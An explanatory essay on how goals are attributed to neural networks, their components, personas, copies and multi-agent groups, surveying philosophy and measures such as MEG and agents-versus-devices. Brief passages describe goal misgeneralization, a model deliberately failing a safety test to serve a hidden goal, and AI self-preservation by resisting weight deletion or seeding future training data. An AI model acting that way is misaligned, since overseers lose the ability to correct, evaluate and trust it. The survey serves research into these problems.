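# One agent or many: attributing goals to neural networks, their parts and groups of them

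## What does it mean to say that a neural network pursues a goal?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. It might take in the pixels of a video game and output a button press, or take in a stretch of text and output a guess at the next word. The people who build and use these systems often describe them as having purposes, saying that a game-playing network wants to win or that a chatbot is trying to help. Philosophers and biologists have argued for decades about describing animals and simple machines this way, and most of the positions in the argument about networks come from that debate.

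A neural network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers those units compute for each input. Engineers choose a training objective, a formula that scores the network's outputs, and a training program sets the weights by repeatedly making small changes that improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, and the score is the reward it collects there. The result is a policy, a rule, usually probabilistic, for choosing an action based on what the system observes.

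We can't infer a network's goal from its training objective alone. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to steer a mouse through the mazes of a simple video game, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The mazes varied, but the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and competently made its way to the top right corner.

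The network could still find its way through mazes it had never seen. But the cheese had always been in the corner during training, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but collects little reward because it appears to optimise something other than what its makers intended. They found the same thing in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent mostly ran past it to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result. In both studies, the problem faded once the coin appeared in more varied places during training.

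"It wants the corner" is still only a hypothesis. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to head for the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favour moving right. There are several accounts of what would make one such description true and the other false, and what counts as evidence depends on the account.

### Goals as successful predictions

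In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett begins with a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She could work from the machine's physical state and the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance, and it would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. She could take the design stance and work from the program, assuming that each part does its job, but by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for their own designers to do this. Or she could assume that the machine has certain information and goals, work out the most rational move given those, and expect the machine to make it. This is the intentional stance, and it is the only one of the three that helps against a good program.

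In that early paper, Dennett declined to claim that the computer really has desires. He ascribed them for practical reasons, and an opponent who disliked the word could use another and make the same predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further, arguing that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the full sense, and that having a belief or a desire is just a matter of the best such interpretation attributing it to the system.

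An obvious objection is that everything would then count as pursuing a goal. Dennett raises it himself with the example of a lectern, which we could describe as a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. Dennett answers that it gives us no prediction we lacked before, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the desires to fit.

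Dennett takes a harder objection from Robert Nozick. Martians who were so good at physics that they could predict human beings particle by particle would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so we may have goals only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett disagrees because he thinks the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can place the same order with many different finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond in the same way. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is, in Dennett's words, "perfectly objective".

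A thermostat barely passes this test. We can credit it with the belief that the room is too cold and the desire that it be warmer. But if the same mechanism were connected to a different sensor and a valve, it would regulate the water in a tank, so hardly anything ties its "desire" to temperature. As a machine gains more ways to sense and act, fewer interpretations of its beliefs and desires fit it, and Dennett sees only a difference of degree between the thermostat and us. A living mouse passes much more easily. If a cat is waiting at one hole and there is cheese at another, anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about its training.

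For the mouse in the video game, "it is after the corner" is a better interpretation than "it is after the cheese", because it predicts what the mouse does when the cheese is not in the corner. Someone who had watched only the training mazes would have had no grounds for choosing between the two, even though the finished weights had already fixed what the network would do in other mazes. So a goal attribution of this kind should state the range of situations it covers, which talk about what a network "wants" usually leaves out. Dennett also accepts that two rival interpretations may sometimes do about equally well, and better than any other. He sees no deeper fact in such cases about which one is right.

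The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that people should ask how much sense it makes to treat an AI system as an agent, given what they know about it, instead of debating whether it "is an agent". Formal measures of goal-directedness are attempts to quantify this.

### Goals as inner states that cause action

A wrong explanation can still predict behavior correctly. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses *Portia* spiders, which make detours around obstacles to reach their prey. The spider appears to survey the terrain and then takes a route on which it loses sight of the prey, which looks like planning. Experiments suggest that it uses a much simpler rule of thumb, setting its direction at each moment by the horizontal lines in its field of vision. Someone who thought the spider was following a plan would often predict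 its detour correctly but be wrong about how it chose its route.

On the representational account, a system has a goal when one of its internal states represents that goal and helps cause the system's behaviour. The representation need not be conscious. Okasha thinks this is the most promising approach for anyone who wants goals to be objective features of the world, largely because behaviour alone is compatible with many different goals. His example is a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. We cannot identify the salmon's goal with the outcome of its swimming, because it can no longer reach the stream, but it can still have a representation of the stream.

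Anything that bears on the inner state then counts as evidence. Okasha describes two tests that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for rats. In one, the experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for food and then makes the food unattractive. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. In the other, the experimenter changes which action produces the food, and the rat has to learn the new connection. Dickinson holds that rats pass both. Okasha considers the second too strict, since a creature might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what.

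Okasha writes that a system can produce goal-directed behaviour by holding a state that represents the goal, comparing it with the actual state, and changing the actual state to match. Thermostats are an awkward case for this account, because the setting on the dial fits the description fairly well. A defender of the account can accept that a thermostat pursues a goal, or can insist that representing a temperature takes more than a dial setting. The second reply requires a theory of representation that explains how much more.

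A traditional chess program is the tidiest case of all. One stretch of its code scores positions and another searches for moves that lead to high scores. Rewrite the scoring code so that it rewards losing pieces, and the same search will set about losing them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about whether AI systems might deceive their trainers, calls this sort of arrangement "clean" goal-directedness: there is a slot for the goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. He contrasts it with a "messy" kind, in which the appearance of a goal emerges from a tangle of heuristics and impulses that particular circumstances set off, and nobody can draw a firm line between what the system is after and what it is good at. He admits that he is not fully clear on the distinction himself, and he puts human beings somewhere in the middle. (You may not want a cookie until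 you walk past the jar.)

Nobody built a representation of a goal into the maze network. Training may have produced something like one, or it may have produced many local habits that together take the network to the corner. Which of these happened would not matter much to Dennett. He thinks it plausible that brains contain inner states that roughly match the beliefs we attribute to people, but he treats this as a further empirical claim, and doubting it gives us no reason to doubt the pattern in the behaviour. For him, an inner feature counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating a system that the intentional stance already fits. The representationalist reverses this order and requires the inner state before the attribution can be true. So the two sides would disagree about a network of local habits that behaved, in every situation anyone tried, exactly as if it had one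 goal.

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein look for both kinds of evidence in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examining a language model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) urges more caution about attributing consciousness to language models than about attributing beliefs and desires to them.

Networks do have one great advantage over rats as objects of study. As *The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, points out, their makers can read and overwrite every computation inside them. Understanding what one has read is another matter, and researchers have a small kit of methods for it:

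- A probe is a small model that learns to read some piece of information, say the position of the cheese, out of a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, though the network may make no use of it.
- Ablation means disabling a component, for instance by setting it to zero, to see what changes. If the mouse can still run mazes but no longer heads for the corner, the component had something to do with the corner.
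- An interchange intervention replaces some activations with those from another input. The researcher runs the network on two mazes, copies a few activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the mouse now behaves as if it were in the first maze in the relevant respect.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers credit with one particular behaviour, usually on the strength of interventions like these.

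### Goals from biology

To say that a heart pumps badly or that an animal has made a mistake, biologists need a standard that it fails to meet. No such standard applies to a planet, which cannot orbit incorrectly. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, compares two accounts of where the standard comes from. On the older account, it comes from selection history. A trait is for whatever effect led natural selection to favour it, so the evidence lies in the past. Barandiaran and Rama instead defend the view that it comes from self-maintenance. A heart is for pumping because the rest of the body depends on its pumping to keep itself going, and the body in turn keeps the heart going. The evidence for this is how the organism works now.

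They extend the idea from organs to behaviour, where habits support one another much as organs do. On their account, a goal-directed action must begin in relation to a goal, adjust when something disturbs it, and end in a way that makes sense, for instance because the animal registers success or gives up and turns to something else.

A living mouse looking for cheese meets both standards. Its ancestors left descendants partly because they found food, and it will die without food. The thermostat and the chess program have no such ancestry, and any purposes they have come from the people who built them. They also don't maintain themselves; a chess program, for example, runs just as well if it loses every game.

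Training preserves changes to the maze network's weights because of the reward they brought. If we count that as a selection history, even though training is not natural selection, the network's function is to reach the cheese, since touching the cheese triggered the reward. A trip to an empty corner is then a malfunction, although from the intentional stance it is a success.

Biologists know of similar cases, so this is less paradoxical than it looks. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton move up and down in the water each day to keep the light around them constant. They track light but benefit from something that varies with it. Wright thought this was oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that the plankton are avoiding predators. Either way, the goal of the behaviour differs from its function. In the same way, the corner seems to be the network's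 goal and the cheese the function of its behaviour. Anyone who infers a network's goal from its training objective confuses goal with function.

Okasha points out that the processes people call goal-directed vary widely, from healing wounds to writing articles, and that humans see purpose everywhere from an early age. If these processes turn out to share no inner mechanism, he thinks we should conclude that many of them are grouped together only because we react to them in the same way.

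### What "one or many" can mean

All of these accounts assume we know which thing is supposed to have the goal. We do know this for a mouse, but for neural networks there are at least four ways to ask whether we are dealing with one agent or several, and people often mix them up.

One can also ask whether a part of a single set of weights pursues a goal. The game-playing agents of Langosco and colleagues had an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the actor learned a direction as its stand-in for the coin, while the critic learned a location. Whether the critic therefore has a goal of its own depends on the account of goals being used. A part to which someone attributes a goal is called a subagent.

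A claim that a network pursues a goal may instead be about a character the network plays. A language model is a network that learns to predict text, and to do this well it must be able to continue the speech of all sorts of people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares such a network to an actor or author who can produce many characters, and regards the assistant that users meet as one of them. Each character, with its own manner and apparent aims, is called a persona. The same set of weights can produce many personas, with no obvious limit on their number.

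A company can run the same weights in many conversations at once, with different activations and different text to go on in each copy. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. He credits this entity with "quasi-desires". What self-preservation would look like depends on what counts as the self. *The Artificial Self* suggests that an AI which took itself to be its weights might resist their deletion, while one which took itself to be a character might try to get its transcripts into the next model's training data. A group of copies that thought of itself as a single being might sacrifice some of its members.

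Finally, engineers can combine different networks in one system, such as one that writes computer code and another that checks it. If a single goal of the group explains what the networks do together, the group is a collective agent. Networks that interact do not always form one. One commenter on *The Artificial Self* contrasts a swarm of coding agents, which share a task by design, with a shopping agent that deals with many sales bots.

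These cases overlap, since one persona can appear in thousands of copies and a joined system may consist of the same model in several roles. Which unit has the goal also depends on the account of goals. On Dennett's view, it is whichever unit gives the best predictions, and there may be more than one. For a representationalist, it depends on where the state that represents the goal is located. A goal trained into the weights is present in every copy, while a goal given in the text of a conversation exists only in the activations of the copy that reads it. If training counts as selection, an account based on selection history favors the weights, because training preserves them. Someone who ties goals to self-maintenance will have trouble finding a candidate at any level, because people keep the machines running.

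## Can goal pursuit be measured from behaviour alone?

Whatever a system does, its behaviour is optimal under some utility function. A utility function scores outcomes, and we can always write one that gives a point for each thing the system actually does and nothing for anything else. Under such a function, even a broken robot twitching on a workbench behaves optimally. Dennett's lectern, described as wanting to stay put, is an informal example of this triviality problem. A measure of goal-directedness (the degree to which pursuit of some goal explains what a system does) is therefore uninformative unless it restricts which utility functions count. One restriction excludes the system's own actions from the utility function, so that it scores only their results. Another allows every utility function but penalises complicated ones.

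### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adopt the first restriction. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies Dennett's test of predictive success. They explain it with another mouse, this one in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and makes one move.

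The calculation starts from a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. One finds the most random policy that achieves each average utility a mouse could get. Entropy is the standard measure of randomness, hence the name. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does, and covering every level of success allows for agents that have a goal but pursue it badly. Here the policies all have the form "go towards the cheese with probability p". A p of 0.5 gives an average utility of 0, and a p of 0.8 gives 0.6.

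The last step is to find the policy in this family that best predicts the real mouse and measure how much better it predicts than a uniform guess. Each prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual move. For a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best predictor is the policy with the same p, and its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best predictor gives that move probability 1, so its average score is 0 and the mouse's MEG is 0.69 nats.

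When there are many decisions in a row, the family of policies still depends on a single number, β, the rationality parameter. An action's probability grows exponentially with β times the value the action leads to. At zero the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the optimum. In full:

MEG = the maximum, over β, of the expected sum over all decisions of [log P_β(action taken) − log(1 / number of options)]

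Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because halving β then gives the same policy. MacDermott and colleagues had to design the score to have this property. They adapted a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. If they had simply plugged a utility function into the older method, the mouse would score higher when the cheese was worth two points than when it was worth one.

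The highest possible MEG score is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A single two-way choice allows up to 0.69 nats, and ten allow up to 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, so it is reasonable that longer tasks, which give more chances to collect evidence, allow higher scores. But this makes raw scores from tasks of different lengths a poor guide to which system pursues its goal more strongly.

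A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. Negative values of β produce policies that do worse than chance, and the most extreme of these predicts the fleeing mouse perfectly. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese, good or bad, is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention an easy fix, putting a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random, but they leave it out for simplicity. The unsigned score can show whether cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

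MEG addresses the triviality problem by requiring the user to name the variables that the utility function may score. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try: favouring getting it, favouring missing it and being indifferent. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, then scores zero, even though its behaviour is fully predictable. If the target variable is its final position instead, the same mouse scores 0.69. In such a small world, the final position is nearly equivalent to the move, so keeping actions out of the utility function doesn't help much when the outcomes reveal the actions.

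MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so they see little point in measuring a language model against the text it outputs. Conversely, leaving out what the system is pursuing gives a strongly goal-directed system a misleadingly low score. A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provided little evidence of goal pursuit.

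They also prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. For example, a system pursuing a certain state of the world next week must score at least as high for pursuing tomorrow's state. This means we can look for evidence without waiting a week, but also that we can't tell from a high score whether the system values an outcome for itself or as a step towards something else.

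MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns in which an agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping off the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they raised the share of random actions from 10% to 90%, the agent's score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to almost nothing. When they let a small neural network search for whichever utility function over positions fitted best, the score fell from 26 to about 0.1. The scores for the true reward were probably so much lower because the policies MEG compares the agent with make a mistake less often when it loses more reward, whereas these agents made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, including at the edge of the cliff. If so, a wrong assumption about how an agent errs can cause the score to leave out most of its goal-directedness.

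In the other experiment, the agents were optimal and the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward dropped from 37.8 to 16.8 at three squares and was 18.9 at four, because success is weaker evidence of trying when the task is easier. The free search scored between 32 and 36 at every goal size. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares described its behaviour better than the true reward did.

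The score also covers only the situations the system meets. In the training mazes of Langosco and colleagues, MEG would have given the same score to the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour after deliberate changes to the environment might separate true goals from such stand-ins, but they leave this to future work.

### Ability and effort

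A system can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, MEG included, mix the two together. They take a goal that someone has given the model in its instructions and ask how much of its ability the model uses to achieve it:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with its capabilities − random performance)

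A model that does as well as its capabilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly. Random behaviour scores 0, and a model that does worse than random gets a negative score, so this measure does distinguish seeking from avoiding. If stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model whose skills would allow 18 centimetres builds a tower of 17, its score is two thirds. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had underestimated what the model could do.

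The "best performance possible" in the denominator is hard to estimate. Everitt and colleagues do it by breaking a task into pieces and testing each piece separately. Their tasks take place in Blocksworld, a text environment with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The experimenters take the size of its errors in that test and add similar errors to the true heights in 10,000 simulated rounds. They then calculate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully in the full task.

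The other tasks work in the same way:

- For cognitive effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- For planning and execution, it also has to build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaces its action with a random one or throws in an excerpt from Wikipedia as a distraction.
- The combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

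Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

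The scores differed from plain success rates. No model did the planning and execution task perfectly, but those two models still scored very high on it because they built as well there as in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when they only had to build, but no better than the other models in the full task, so they scored lower. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the tasks and, except for the Gemini models, roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

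These models are old, and the experimenters had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those often made up the environment's replies. The numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to later systems. The method also assumes that a short subtask brings out a model's full ability. Everitt and colleagues support this by showing that the longer text in the larger tasks doesn't explain the drop in performance. But they point out that a model may have learned in training to keep its answers short and finish quickly. Gemini's single round of measurements could then be a sensible choice for a system with two goals, only one of which was in the instructions.

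### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with pure chance, which is a weak opponent. A clock's behaviour is far from random, and we explain it perfectly well without asking what the clock wants. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg put a mechanical explanation in the place of chance. A device, in their terms, is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a utility function together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for it. They start by giving the two hypotheses equal probability and update with Bayes' rule:

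P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The probability of the behaviour given "agent" is an average over all the candidate goals, and given "device" an average over all the candidate rules. A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is borderline, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device.

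Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices were rules for choosing a move based on the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. The table gives each explanation's score in nats, and a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
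|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably a device (92%) |

The gap of about 7 nats for the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because the model for that case allowed occasional switches. With one fixed goal, the agent explanation would have needed 92 nats, more than the rival explanation.

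So the verdict depends on which goals the test includes. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, though Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the wall-follower wants to avoid them. They call the resulting probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

The same difficulty returns when Orseau and colleagues admit every computable rule to the menu and give shorter ones more weight. This weighting is the complexity penalty that should have prevented triviality. But a short program that works out the best action for any goal is itself a rule, so any agent is also a device with a slightly longer description, which weakens the contrast between the two. They also consider penalising rules for computing time, but the agent explanation's planning would go unpenalised, and everything may start to look like an agent. As a remedy, they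 suggest counting the length of the utility function twice, which compensates roughly but has no deeper justification. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also use Bayes' rule to choose between agent and device, and regard their sampling method as a rough approximation of Orseau's averages.

### The mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Several of their examples are aimed at MEG.

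If the cheese is removed from the grid, no strategy is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as it possibly could. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the definition then lets any system count as pursuing anything beyond its influence. But MEG gives the mouse a score of zero. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that utility is the random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard know of this proof and reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but a score of zero means no evidence of a goal, however many behaviours share it. The example does reveal a different weakness in MEG. A mouse that searches desperately for cheese that isn't there also scores zero, as would Okasha's salmon on its way to a dried-up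 stream.

Rajcic and Søgaard's stone that craves cheese can't move, so it has no influence on the outcome either, and they grant that the same proof may cover it. They are less sure about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, since this mouse does make choices. The definition seems to cover the mouse too, because both choices have the same utility and the score is again zero. That would change if the utility function also counted how long the mouse took to fall in, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that someone has to decide whether to include that. They suggest that the measure of Everitt and colleagues could handle the stone and the black hole, because it takes a system's capabilities into account. Applied literally, though, the formula for GD gives zero divided by zero, because the best possible performance equals random performance.

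It is harder to determine how specific a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal and ask whether the mouse wanted that too. None of the measures can settle which description is right. In CliffWorld, for example, the narrower goal fitted better than the true one. Further tests, such as offering the mouse a different cheese, can rule out particular answers, but someone has to think of each alternative first.

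Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. Each can see what the other does, and if they are competing, the best move for one depends on how the other decides. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may have a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram now contains a loop, which MEG's mathematics doesn't allow, and game-theoretic methods for breaking such loops need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. (Causal models with several agents exist, and they matter for the question of group goals.) A partial solution is to hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat that mouse as part of the other's environment. This scores the other mouse against that particular rival, but not against a rival that adapts.

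Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well a formal model fits a system and reveal no property of the system itself. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations. Much of this is not in dispute, since Orseau and colleagues call their own probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG is relative to the chosen variables. But once the variables and the environment are fixed, the system's behaviour determines the score, whatever the observer thinks. Dennett called the success of the intentional stance objective in this sense. The objections do rule out using a single number for how goal-directed a system is without specifying the goal, the options and the surroundings.

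### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Finding out which goal a system pursues is a separate problem from deciding whether it pursues one, and it has its own proven limits. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain hidden about an agent's reward even if we knew exactly how the agent turns its reward into actions and could watch it forever. The reward is only partially identifiable, which means that the evidence can narrow down the possible rewards but not single out one.

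One way to change a reward without changing behaviour is potential shaping. Give every position s in a maze an arbitrary number Φ(s). Pay the mouse that number whenever it enters a position and charge it that number whenever it leaves:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next position) − Φ(current position)

Here γ is the factor by which the mouse discounts rewards that come one step later. Along any route the added rewards and penalties cancel, except for the penalty on the starting position, which is the same for all routes, so the best route stays the best. A mouse that cares only about cheese will therefore behave exactly like one that also enjoys entering the kitchen and dislikes leaving it by a matching amount.

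When outcomes depend partly on chance, more changes to the rewards are undetectable from behaviour. If a gust of wind might carry the mouse to either of two squares, we can raise the reward for one and lower it for the other without affecting its choices, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of change and the previous one are the only ones that can't be detected from the behaviour of agents that make worse mistakes less often, according to an exact and known formula. A perfect agent's behaviour reveals less about its rewards, because its choices show which actions are best but not by how much. If we understand how an agent makes mistakes, we can also use them to infer how strongly it prefers one action to another.

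This ambiguity often doesn't matter. Someone who only wants to compute the best behaviour in the same environment can use any reward that fits. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity can become severe when the environment changes. Wherever actions have even slightly different effects than before, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may favour any action at all. (The proof relies on rewards that can depend on where an action leads.) Observing the agent in several environments should reduce the ambiguity, and this is also how Langosco and colleagues found that their agent was heading for the corner.

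In practice, nobody knows exactly how an agent turns reward into action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the rule assumed for this is wrong. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but neither is true. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far an agent may depart from each of the standard rules before the method infers a wrong reward. They don't expect anyone to eliminate errors in the assumed rule, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

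Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumed rule. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the complete policy cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward some planner produces that policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy is enough to prove this.

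The natural reply is that such a planner is absurd and that we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Any such pair has to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward that is always zero;
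- a planner that grabs whatever pays most right now, with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does anyway, which is the broken robot from the triviality problem;
- a planner that always picks the worst-paid action, with a penalty for doing what the agent does anyway.

The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For humans, these details include how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and label it a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

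Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we take any explanation, reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. A mouse that reaches the cheese four times out of five may want the cheese and sometimes fail, or it may want to avoid the cheese and be very bad at it. Watching it in more mazes doesn't help, because the incompetent planner will be just as incompetent there.

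Armstrong and Mindermann ask why nobody takes the second description of the mouse seriously. They argue that people share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which we could not have learned from observation alone. The behavioural measures also rely on such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes a best action, and Everitt and colleagues assume that a model does its best on small tasks. These assumptions are sensible, but someone who rejects them can accept all the data and still deny that the system has the goal. Researchers who study a neural network can at least look for the planner itself. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that someone who reverse-engineered the algorithm a network has learned might be able to identify which variables it is trying to influence, in a way that still holds when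 its surroundings change.

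## What do a network's internals show about its goals?

A system's behaviour can be misleading about its goal. The system may fail because it lacks the ability, or behave well because that serves some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons to examine a model's activations as well as its actions. A model with a goal its makers would reject might still follow instructions, or deliberately fail a safety test, if that helped it reach the goal.

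Arghal and colleagues had planned to test language models in mazes that stayed partly hidden until the model explored them. But the models, including GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, kept retracing their steps and heading for dead ends they had already seen. This could have meant that the models weren't pursuing the goal or that they were bad at using what they had already seen, so the researchers switched to mazes that the model could see in full.

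If a probe can read the cheese's position from the activations of a network that steers a mouse through a maze, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. If researchers overwrite the information and the mouse changes course, the network does use it, though not necessarily to pursue the cheese, since a network that avoids cheese also needs to know where it is. The network pursues the cheese only if it chooses moves because they lead there and finds other moves when something blocks the way. People often report the first two findings as if they showed that a network pursues a goal.

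### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose weights anyone can download. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid by choosing one step at a time. It received the grid as text, with one token (the unit of text that a language model reads) for each cell. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side, with six wall densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

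The main score was the share of moves that lay on a shortest route. On average it fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a grid harder, and no score changed significantly. The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues, which ran to the right wherever the coin was, would have failed a test like this.

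When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in 100% of runs. When there was no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal a little less often than it did without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the instructions was competing with an association from the training text, where keys usually mean progress in a game. The behaviour fits either a weak second goal or just a bad habit.

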